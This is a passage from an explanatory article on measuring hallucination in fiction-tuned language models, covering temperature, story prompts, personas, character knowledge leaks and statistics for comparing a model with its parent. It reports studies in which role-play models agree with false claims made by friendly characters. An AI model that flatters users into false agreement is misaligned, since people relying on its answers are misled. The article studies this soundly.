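| Model favours the true year | 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 9% |
| Model favours the true year | 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 30% |
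| Model favours the true year | 1.5 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 41% |
| Model favours a false year | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.11 | 76% |
| Model favours a false year | 1 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 70% |
| Model favours a false year | 1.5 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 68% |

A low temperature helps only when the model's most likely answer is true. If that answer is 1852 and the year is wrong, lowering the temperature makes the error more frequent, and at zero the model gives 1852 every time. A user who asked three times might take the matching answers as evidence that the year was right. Kalai and colleagues' safeguard of answering twice would also miss this error. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) states that a low temperature can reduce variation between runs but can't prevent errors that come from missing, outdated or incorrect associations in the weights.

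Temperature can also change the guess rate. Suppose a model, asked what year someone died, has a 0.40 probability of answering "I don't know" and a 0.06 probability of giving each of ten wrong years. Its guess rate is 60% at a temperature of 1, 18% at 0.5 and 74% at 1.5, because a lower temperature favors the most likely answer, which here is "I don't know". But a real model builds its reply token by token, so if it is more likely to begin with "He died in" than with "I don't", a low temperature will make it guess more often.

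### Measured effects on factual answers

Recent tests have found that changing the temperature between 0 and 1, the range most people use, has small effects on factual recall. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, asked four open models 1,094 closed-book questions about obscure facts on which sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. They ran every question at temperatures of 0 and 1 and kept everything else the same. The share of questions for which a model recalled both versions changed by less than half a percentage point. The share for which it recalled neither, or added a wrong answer, changed by at most 1.4 points, and not always in the same direction.

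Results are similar when models answer from a supplied text. In *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026), most models' scores changed by at most 0.02 between temperatures of 0 and 1. The exception was Falcon-7B, a small, older model. Its score for agreement with the reference answers fell from 0.60 to 0.47 on one set of questions.

Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, ran a much larger test of this kind, with 35 open models and four temperatures from 0 to 1. Some questions asked about people or things that the documents never mentioned, so any specific answer was an invention. A model's overall accuracy rarely varied by more than three points across temperatures, while the best and worst models were more than 70 points apart.

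Roig also argues that setting the temperature to zero can increase fabrication, because one or another of three higher settings gave the lowest fabrication rate in 53% of 90 comparisons. If temperature made no difference, that would have happened about 75% of the time, so zero did better than chance. He has stronger evidence that, with long documents, a temperature of zero made models much more likely to repeat themselves endlessly, which would matter to anyone generating long chapters.

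Older work found larger effects, mostly because it tested higher temperatures. Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025), in *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*, asked five models closed-book questions at temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0, with ten attempts at each. Accuracy fell steadily for every model, and small Llama models lost more than 60% of their accuracy in some cases. However, the researchers used only questions that each model had answered correctly at a temperature of zero. This excluded cases where the model's most likely answer was false, so a higher temperature could not have improved accuracy.

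They define a fact's breaking temperature as the temperature at which a model starts to get the fact wrong more than half the time. In the first case above, with only three candidate years, the breaking temperature for the year of Larrey's death would be about 2.3. It would be lower in a real model, which chooses from many thousands of tokens, because the wrong ones together gain a lot of probability as the temperature rises.

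### What a higher temperature does for a story

Writers raise the temperature because they expect livelier prose. *Before and After Temperature* (Parupudi, Ponnada and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 500 creative prompts, including story openings and scenes to continue. The model answered each prompt at three temperatures, and two other models ranked the answers for creativity.

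| Temperature | Ranked first by GPT-4o | Ranked first by Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 217 prompts | 248 prompts |
| 0.8 | 293 prompts | 321 prompts |
| 1.5 | at most 1 | at most 1 |

(The columns add up to more than 500 because the judges could declare ties.)

Three of the researchers also ranked the results for 150 prompts without knowing the temperatures. They saw almost no difference between 0.3 and 0.8, and ranked 1.5 last nearly every time. At 1.5 the text was incoherent, and the program picked a token outside the model's 200 most likely candidates in 88% of positions. The researchers had instructions to penalise incoherence, which made a low ranking for 1.5 more likely, but few novelists would want incoherent text either.

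Most programs also discard the least likely tokens before picking one, which should limit the effect of a high temperature. *Top-H Decoding* (2025) reports that creative text still became notably less coherent at higher temperatures under two common methods of doing this, and proposes another that preserved coherence better. *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2024) found that temperature was only weakly correlated with the novelty of stories and moderately correlated with their incoherence.

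A writer who lowers the temperature from 1 to 0.3 probably loses little creativity, but may also gain little accuracy. Temperature is a plausible cause of many false answers only when an app sets it well above 1 or uses a small, old model. Some current models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, don't offer the setting.

### Questions asked after a story

The probability of each token depends on all the text before it, so a chapter of a story can change the model's answer to a question that follows it. If the chapter describes a surgeon using ether at Waterloo in 1815, and the user then asks when surgeons first used ether, the model may answer from the chapter instead of from what it learned in training.

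*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) measured this pull with false statements about matters such as a company's headquarters or a book's author. The prompt either stated the false claim briefly before the question or elaborated on it in a fluent passage of about 120 tokens. All 31 models were more likely to give the false answer after the passage than after the brief statement. The probability rose by 0.19 in the median model, with increases ranging from 0.01 to 0.57. A chapter is much longer than these passages and states its false details less directly, so the pull after a real story could be stronger or weaker.

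Following the chapter is a mistake only if the question was about the real world, so it helps to say so when asking.

Models in Roig's test also invented more answers as the documents they were given grew longer. GLM 4.6 invented answers to 7% of the questions about things that weren't in the documents when these filled 32,000 tokens, and to 72% at 200,000. Qwen3 Next's rate rose only from 7% to 11%. A novel of 100,000 words takes up very roughly 130,000 tokens. If a novelist pastes in a whole manuscript and asks for the name of Pieter's regiment, which the manuscript never gives, a model may therefore invent one, even if it would have replied that the name was missing when given a single chapter. Roig's documents were business-style records generated from templates, so the figures for novels could differ.

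### Answers from a persona

A persona describes who the model should be, such as a physician or a Napoleonic sergeant. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) tested expert personas on six models. In all four subject groups of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, models answered less accurately with an expert persona than without one. The shortest persona reduced accuracy the least. On MT-Bench, which scores written replies, personas lowered the humanities score by 0.20 and the coding score by 0.65.

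The paper suggests that a persona puts the model into an instruction-following mode at the expense of recalling facts. If so, a long character sheet might impair recall more than a one-line role, even when the character is a scholar. But the personas tested were experts, not fictional characters, and a multiple-choice test can't show whether a persona makes a model abstain less. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) comes closer to addressing that question. It treats unsupported real-world details as a possible drawback of giving a model a role, and scores them separately from how well the model plays it.

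The user's persona also affects accuracy. In *Who's Asking?* (2025), the prompt described the person asking the question. Accuracy on a set of biomedical questions fell by up to 55% of its original value when the description was unrelated to the subject, while almost all the models did better when it matched. In role-play, the user also speaks as a character, so the same model might give a worse answer to a question about field surgery when a drummer boy asks it than when a surgeon does.

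### True of the world, wrong for the character

A character should say only what that character could know or believe, so a line of dialogue is judged by a different standard from an answer. In the table, the novelist's hero is talking to an army surgeon in June 1815.

| What the surgeon says | True of the world | Right for the character |
|---|---|---|
| The battle took place on a Sunday | Yes | Yes |
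| Surgeons will take up ether in the 1840s | Yes | No |
| Bad air causes typhus | No | Yes |
| He has given ether for ten years | No | No |

A closed-book test would count the remark about the 1840s as correct and the one about bad air as an error, while a test of role-play should do the opposite. Researchers call both kinds of error hallucination, so most of the statements counted in a "character hallucination" rate can be true, and the rate can't be used as a guess rate.

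Sadeq, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Fictional Character Role-Play*, blamed made-up facts in role-play on the model's general knowledge, which leads characters to talk about things they could not know. They built a dataset of more than 2,000 characters and 72,000 interviews, including 18,000 adversarial questions. Their method, RoleFact, uses a preset confidence threshold to limit the model's use of what it learned in training. It raised the factual precision of replies to the adversarial questions by 18% and reduced errors about time by 44% in interviews where the date mattered.

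Later work tested whether models fail to notice that a character couldn't know the answer to a question, or notice and answer anyway. In *CHARM*, Han, Park and colleagues (2026) used 40 real and fictional characters from five regions. They first asked the model, playing each character, whether it had heard of something such as a modern invention or a person from another fictional world. The right answer was always no. In a separate run, they asked a multiple-choice question about the same thing, and the right choice was to decline to answer.

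| Model | Denied knowing of it | Declined the question about it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 19% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87% | 45% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 94% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94% | 38% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 88% | 41% |
| Qwen3 8B | 63% | 60% |

Most of the models could identify what the character didn't know, but often answered the question anyway. Han and colleagues then looked at the cases in which a character had denied knowing of a person from another world but still answered correctly. They had the model play that person and asked it further questions about them. In five of the six models, 78% to 100% of those cases passed this check, so the correct answers came from facts the models had failed to withhold, not from lucky guesses.

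Models usually fabricate less as they learn more, but they may make this kind of error more often. Characters from English-speaking countries and Spain broke the rule more often than characters from Korea and Indonesia. Han and colleagues think this may be because models know more about the first group. A fiction-tuned model that has forgotten some history could do better on such a test because it has less knowledge to reveal.

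### Characters who overhear too much

A character can also reveal facts from the prompt that the character shouldn't know yet. For example, a novelist's notes for a scene might name the thief before the hero has found out who it is, and the model may have the hero name him anyway. This contradicts the facts of the story, but it isn't evidence of what the model knows about the world.

Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, studied such leaks in 480 short scenes. In one, two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in the warehouse. A character who doesn't understand Spanish overhears them, and a companion asks what they said. Each scene has a twin that differs only in the hidden object and place. Zhang used the twin to correct for lucky guesses:

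net use = share of replies that use the scene's own hidden fact − share that use the twin's

Net use is the percentage of replies that mention the mirror or the warehouse minus the percentage that mention the twin's object or place, so 80% and 8% give 72 points. Across 11 open models, it was 67 points for speech the character couldn't understand and 72 for speech the character couldn't hear. Most of the models answered correctly when asked directly what the character could perceive. One model had a character complain that he couldn't understand a word of a conversation about an envelope, and then mention the parking lot.

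Zhang suggests that models learned this from fiction, which often translates foreign speech for the reader and includes details a character failed to notice. Asking the model to write the line as the scene's author instead of playing the character lowered the leak by only six points, so role-play itself explains little of it. Temperature also explains little, since setting it to 0.7 changed four models' results by at most four points.

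Five of six proprietary models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, rarely leaked. Claude Sonnet 5.5 leaked more often. Its net use for speech in an unknown language was 26 points, but fell to 3 when it reasoned for longer. *ANIMASK* (2026), which runs characters through simulated story worlds, also found modest rates, with audits detecting leaks in 8% to 15% of the characters played by each of six models, according to the published counts.

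The layout and content of a prompt can greatly change how much a model invents. Gemma-4-31B went from 0 to 62 points when Zhang changed only how the prompt set out the state of the scene. For Qwen3.8-27B, a different character description alone raised the figure from 9 to 68. Two apps could therefore get very different characters from the same model.

The best remedy was to remove the secret from the prompt. When Zhang gave the models only what the character could observe, the average leak in the second part of the study fell from 61 points to zero, and characters still reported what they were allowed to know. A novelist can do the same by leaving the thief's name out of the notes for that scene. This doesn't work for the surgeon who predicts ether, because the model learned that fact in training.

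### Characters who agree with their friends

A character may also accept a false claim because of who makes it. *SHARP* (Kong, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on five models fine-tuned for role-play, so its results are direct evidence about fiction-tuned models, though the models are old and small, with about 7 billion parameters each. The researchers took simple facts from a database of common knowledge and turned half of them into false claims. Other characters then presented these claims to the protagonist as their own opinions, and a program judged whether the protagonist agreed.

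The protagonists tended to side with their friends. Harry Potter, for instance, agreed with Ron and disagreed with Malfoy, whether or not the claim was true. The table shows the speaker's average effect across the models and stories.

| Effect of the speaker | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| Extra agreement with false claims when a friend made them | 15.7 points | 8.7 points |
| Extra disagreement with true claims when an enemy made them | 12.9 points | 14.3 points |

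Missing knowledge probably doesn't explain these gaps, because the claims were deliberately easy and friends and enemies made the same ones. The difference between Ron and Malfoy comes from the prompt, which says who is speaking. Training may still determine how strongly a model responds to that information, and Kong and colleagues argue that common ways of training role-play models let style obscure knowledge.

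The overall error rates are harder to interpret because they count neutral replies as errors. Pygmalion, one of the five models, failed to reject 76% of the false claims and failed to accept 60% of the true ones. With neutral replies left out, its error rate was 13%, the lowest of the five, and the highest was 26%. A model that often gives neutral replies while playing a character may be evasive without stating anything false.

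Kong and colleagues don't regard all of this behaviour as a fault, since a game in which Harry trusted Malfoy as much as Ron would be a poor imitation of the books. But it is a risk for users who play a character's friend and also rely on the answers. If the novelist, playing the surgeon's oldest comrade, says they both used ether at Leipzig, a loyal character may well agree even if that is false.

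## Finding the cause in a particular fiction model

If a fiction model wrongly agrees that surgeons used ether at Leipzig, it may have forgotten the history of anaesthesia, learned to guess, or agreed because it was playing a loyal comrade. A developer can't tell which from one false answer. To find out, the developer can give the same questions to the fiction model and its parent, the model that the developer fine-tuned, and count each model's right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

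### The matched comparison

The developer has to compare the fiction model with its parent, the model it was trained from. If the parent was a pretrained model, comparing the fiction model with a finished assistant instead would mix the effects of the stories with those of the assistant's own training, which may have taught it to abstain. A pretrained model may need a few sample questions and answers in the prompt, including one "I don't know", to reply in a usable form. If so, the fiction model should get the same samples.

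Both models answer every question in three conditions, with the same sampling settings and the same grader:

- **Plain question.** The prompt asks when the surgeon Larrey died and tells the model that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer.
- **Question inside a story.** A student puts the same question to a historian, and the model speaks for the historian. The story takes place today, because a character living in 1815 would be right not to know.
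- **Question after a story.** The model reads several pages of fiction and then gets the plain question, with a reminder that it concerns the real world.

The stories must not mention the answer or a false version of it, or the test would measure copying. The grader also has to accept abstentions made in character, such as a historian saying he would need to look up the date.

| Result | Likely explanation |
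|---|---|
| The fiction model gets fewer plain questions right, at the same guess rate | Training widened its knowledge gap |
| It gets as many plain questions right but abstains less | Training raised its guess rate |
| The two models match on plain questions, and both do worse with a story | The prompt causes the extra errors |
| They match on plain questions, and only the fiction model does worse with a story | Training made the model more sensitive to story prompts |
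| They match in every condition | The parent had the same fault, or the app's settings cause it |

A wider gap on plain questions may mean that the model lost facts, or only that it declines to answer more often. The developer can check by asking again with an instruction to make a best guess, as Kalai and colleagues did with GPT-5-mini. If most of the missing answers come back, the model had become more likely to decline.

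### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer asks a fiction model and its parent 200 plain questions about military history and 200 about European geography.

| Subject and model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Knowledge gap | Guess rate | Wrong-answer share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History, parent | 100 | 60 | 40 | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| History, fiction model | 96 | 80 | 24 | 52% | 77% | 40% |
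| Geography, parent | 124 | 38 | 38 | 38% | 50% | 19% |
| Geography, fiction model | 88 | 58 | 54 | 56% | 52% | 29% |

The wrong-answer share rises by 10 points in both subjects. Because that share equals the knowledge gap times the guess rate, the developer can split the rise exactly into two parts:

rise = change in gap × average guess rate + change in guess rate × average gap

In history, the gap grew by 2 points and the average guess rate is about 68%, so forgetting accounts for 1.4 points of the rise. The guess rate grew by about 17 points and the average gap is 51%, so extra guessing accounts for the other 8.6 points. In geography, forgetting accounts for 9.2 points and extra guessing for 0.8.

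The same rise therefore needs a different remedy in each subject. Rewarding the model for abstaining could reduce the errors in history. For geography, the developer would do better to repeat the training with a method that protects old facts, such as the self-distillation Kaplan and colleagues used.

The developer then repeats the questions with the stories. This table gives the wrong-answer shares.

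| Subject and model | Plain question | Inside a story | After a story |
|---|---|---|---|
| History, parent | 30% | 38% | 31% |
| History, fiction model | 40% | 48% | 41% |
| Geography, parent | 19% | 21% | 20% |
| Geography, fiction model | 29% | 45% | 31% |

In history, putting the question inside a story raises the share of wrong answers by 8 points for both models. That increase comes from the prompt, while the 10-point difference between the models comes from training. In geography, the story adds 2 points for the parent but 16 for the fiction model, which gets 84 questions right inside the story, gets 90 wrong, and abstains on 26. Its knowledge gap rises only from 56% to 58%, but its guess rate rises from 52% to 78%. Training has made this model abstain less on geography questions when it speaks as a character, an effect that a test with only plain questions would not have shown. Reading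 a story first makes almost no difference to either model.

### How many questions are enough

Chance could account for some of these differences. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard calculation. If a model gets a share r of n independent questions wrong, then:

standard error = √(r × (1 − r) / n)

standard error of a difference = √(first error² + second error²)

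With 200 questions, rates of 30% and 40% have standard errors of 3.2 and 3.5 points, and the standard error of their difference is 4.7 points. Multiplying that by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of about 9 points, so the 10-point rise on history questions could plausibly be anything from 1 to 19 points.

The developer can narrow the margin by pairing the two models' answers to each question, since both answered the same ones. If the models tend to fail on the same questions, most of the variation in difficulty cancels out. Suppose that only the fiction model failed on 34 history questions and only the parent failed on 14. The difference is still 20 questions, or 10 points, but the margin falls to between 6 and 7 points. If training truly added 10 points, the paired test would also detect the rise more often, about 85% of the time compared with about 56% for the test with the wider margin.

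Some of the remaining noise comes from the model, which may answer the same question differently on another run. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates this noise from noise from the choice of questions. Asking each question several times and averaging the scores reduces the model's noise. For a hypothetical test of 198 questions, Miller calculates that asking each question ten times instead of once would lower the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. He advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because that changes the behaviour under study.

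Twenty questions about each of ten surgeons give less information than 200 independent questions, because errors about one person tend to cluster. On a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the true standard error was three times the estimate that treats questions as independent. For the same reason, 200 questions asked in three conditions are not equivalent to 600 independent questions. *evalci* (2026) describes free software that handles both pairing and related questions.

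Guess rates are less certain than wrong-answer shares because they leave out the questions a model got right, so they are based on fewer questions. In the geography example, there were 76 for the parent and 112 for the fiction model. The guess rate rose by 2 points, with a margin of error of nearly 15 points if the developer treats the two sets of questions as separate samples. The test shows that the fiction model lost knowledge of geography, but it can't rule out a substantial rise in guessing.

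### Comparing subjects

Testing whether training did more harm in history than in geography takes more data, because the developer has to compare two rises, each with its own margin of error of 8 or 9 points. The difference between them has a margin of about 12 points, and reducing that to 9 takes about twice as many questions in each subject. With only 200 in each, the developer could easily miss the difference between a true rise of 15 points in one subject and 5 in the other.

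A developer who tests every subject and reports the worst may also be reporting a chance result. If training had no effect on any of AA-Omniscience's 42 topics, testing each at the 5% level would still produce about two false alarms on average. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 88%.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies every p-value by the number of tests. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if training had no effect.) The Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which *Incoherent Values?* (2026) uses, is less strict. It keeps the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings to 5%. The developer sorts the p-values and multiplies the smallest by 42, the second by 42/2, the third by 42/3, and so on. In this made-up case, the remaining 38 p-values are larger still:

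| Topic | P-value | Bonferroni | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval history | 0.0004 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| Heraldry | 0.0011 | 0.046 | 0.023 |
| Pharmacology | 0.0030 | 0.126 | 0.042 |
| Contract law | 0.0200 | 0.840 | 0.210 |

Without a correction, all four topics would pass the 5% threshold. Two pass with Bonferroni and three with Benjamini–Hochberg.

*Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) used 720 paired tests of this kind to compare four models' answers under different personas in 18 subjects. Only five differences were significant, and two remained significant after a Bonferroni correction within each group of personas.

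Corrections also make real effects harder to detect. In simulations from *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), tests on right-or-wrong scores detected a real effect 26% of the time with Benjamini–Hochberg and 21% with Bonferroni. A developer who cares about two or three subjects should name them before testing. One who wants to search all 42 can treat the first round as exploratory, then retest the worst few with new questions.

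The original public sample of AA-Omniscience is too small to compare topics, as Jackson and colleagues warned. It has 600 questions, or about 14 per topic, so a wrong-answer share of 35% on one topic would have a margin of error of about 25 percentage points. The sample can show whether fine-tuning raised the overall guess rate, but not whether it raised the rate in a single topic such as law.

### Scores that attribute errors to the prompt or the model

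Anh-Hoang and colleagues proposed a way to attribute hallucinations that doesn't need a parent model. They gave five open models five styles of prompt, from plain questions to misleading ones, and defined two scores:

prompt sensitivity = average distance between one model's error rate under each prompt and its own mean

model variability = average distance between each model's error rate under one prompt and the mean of all models

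A model with error rates of 20%, 25%, 30%, 35% and 40% under the five prompts has a mean error rate of 30%. The five rates differ from that mean by an average of 6 percentage points, so the model's prompt sensitivity is 0.06. The researchers call a score high if it is above the median for the five models, which is 0.079 for prompt sensitivity and 0.057 for model variability. They attribute the errors to the prompt when only prompt sensitivity is high, to the model when only model variability is high, and to both when both scores are high. If both scores are low, they treat the errors as noise.

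| Model | Prompt sensitivity | Model variability | Published label |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 13B | 0.091 | 0.045 | Prompt |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 0.083 | 0.062 | Mixed |
| Gwen | 0.079 | 0.057 | Mixed |
| Mistral 7B | 0.078 | 0.053 | Mixed |
| DeepSeek 67B | 0.060 | 0.080 | Model |

The labels don't follow the rule consistently. Mistral is below both medians, so its errors should count as noise. Gwen is exactly on both medians, so adding a sixth model could shift either median and change Gwen's label. With 100 questions per model, a gap of 0.001 between Mistral and Gwen is not meaningful. Model variability is defined per prompt, but the table gives one score per model, and the paper doesn't explain the conversion. The paper also reports results for GPT-4 but later states that GPT-4 was not among the models evaluated.

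A deeper flaw of model variability is that it measures how much models differ, not how many errors come from their training. If all five models lacked the date of Larrey's death and guessed wrong, their error rates would be identical, so variability would be zero even though every error came from the models. Anh-Hoang and colleagues take errors that all models share as a sign of a bad prompt. But the chatbots that gave three wrong titles for Adam Kalai's dissertation had been asked a clear question.

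A third score is meant to show when a prompt and a model together amplify hallucinations. For a full table of prompts and models, its formula reduces to the average squared interaction, where the interaction is what remains after subtracting the average effects of each prompt and each model. Because the interaction is squared, the score rises just as much when a combination reduces errors as when it adds them.

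None of the three scores counts abstentions, so they can't separate causes of fabrication such as a knowledge gap and a readiness to guess. Varying the prompt while keeping the model fixed is still a sound idea, and the matched comparison does this too. It replaces the unrelated models with the fiction model's parent, which differs only in its training.

### When the average hides the changes

Another weakness of prompt sensitivity is that an average can stay the same while individual answers change. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) tested 16 models on eight question sets, most of them multiple-choice, and varied the structure of the prompt, for example by shuffling the options. On Med-HALT, a medical test, the older open models GPT-NeoX, Pythia and BLOOM each scored 28% or 29%, and changing the prompt's structure moved those scores by well under a percentage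 point. Yet each model changed its answer to more than half of the questions in at least one version of the prompt.

For each question, the researchers calculated the chance that two randomly chosen versions of the prompt would produce the same answer. They called an error prompt-agnostic if that chance was at least 80%, which means roughly nine out of ten versions agreed. They attributed answers below that level to randomness, even if the answer to the standard prompt was right. Models with similar scores on TruthfulQA and Med-HALT made mostly prompt-agnostic errors on the first and mostly random errors on the second.

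Errors that stay the same when a question is reworded and errors that change can both come from the model. If a model gives 1852 as the year of Larrey's death however the user asks, it has probably learned a false association. If it gives 1852, 1838 or 1847 depending on harmless changes in wording, it probably never learned the date and is guessing. Rewording can't supply a date the model never learned, so the prompt isn't to blame for these varying answers. A prompt is a cause when a particular feature of it, such as a false hint or a character to play, shifts many answers in the same direction.

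*Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) is a simpler test of the link between rare facts and fabrication. The researchers asked DeepSeek-R1 who wrote 1,004 academic works, wording the question three ways. With each wording, the model invented more about works with few citations, and average error rates hardly changed between wordings. This suggests that the effect of rarity doesn't depend on how the question is phrased. But the study reports averages, so individual answers may have changed, and none of the wordings put the question in a story.

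### Set-up errors

A difference between two models can also come from the software that runs them. Every chat model needs messages in a particular layout, and a file called a chat template converts the conversation into that layout. Fafuła found that the uncensored Gemma model in his study came with an older template than the original model's. The older template put the system prompt inside brackets and turned its line breaks into visible code. He discarded the entire run and collected the data again with the original model's template. A developer can catch this kind of error by printing the final text each model receives and checking that the two are identical, or at least by comparing the number of tokens.

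People who run models at home often use compressed weights, which store each number less precisely to save memory. Fafuła's pilot study compared two models compressed with different tools, and the uncensored one seemed to have stopped expressing doubt. When he repeated the comparison with uncompressed weights, the uncensored Gemma model's stated confidence was slightly lower than the original's. Five runs of the same decision disagreed in 45% of cases in the pilot, compared with 5% to 9% in the later study, and he attributes much of the pilot's instability to compression and a complicated prompt. A developer should therefore compare uncompressed versions of both models, or compress both with the same tool and settings. If users will run the compressed version, the developer should test that version separately.

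Reasoning settings can completely hide a change in a model's behaviour. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Jerry Kaplan (2026; not the Kaplan of the forgetting experiments) fine-tuned a small Qwen model on medical advice, some of it harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its behaviour looked normal until 90% of the advice was harmful. With the same weights but reasoning switched off, its behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share grew. He measured traits such as self-interest, not factual errors, but a fiction model could show the same pattern. Role-play apps may turn reasoning off to save time, so a developer should test both settings.

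Hidden system prompts are harder to account for. A role-play app's prompt may include an instruction never to break character, which would make the model less likely to admit ignorance. Comparing the app with a parent model that has no such instruction would measure the effect of the instruction as well as the training. If the weights are public, the developer can run both models with the same system prompt. If they aren't, an outsider can still compare the app's answers to plain questions with its answers to questions in a story, but can't tell how much of the result is due to fine-tuning.

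Companies also update models without changing their names. Kaplan cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. If a developer tests the parent in March and the fiction model in May, they could mistake the effect of an update for an effect of fine-tuning. Running the two models alternately over the same few days reduces this risk, as does asking the parent some of its questions again at the end.

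Kaplan recommends checks that would expose many of these problems. One is to compare two runs of the same model, which should differ only by chance. Another is to measure a change of known size. For example, the developer could tell the fiction model's parent to answer every question, and confirm that the test detects the rise in its guess rate. He also recommends stating how large an effect the test could have missed. In the history example, the knowledge gap grew by only 2 points, but with a margin of about 10, the fiction model could have forgotten the answers to as many as 12% of the questions.
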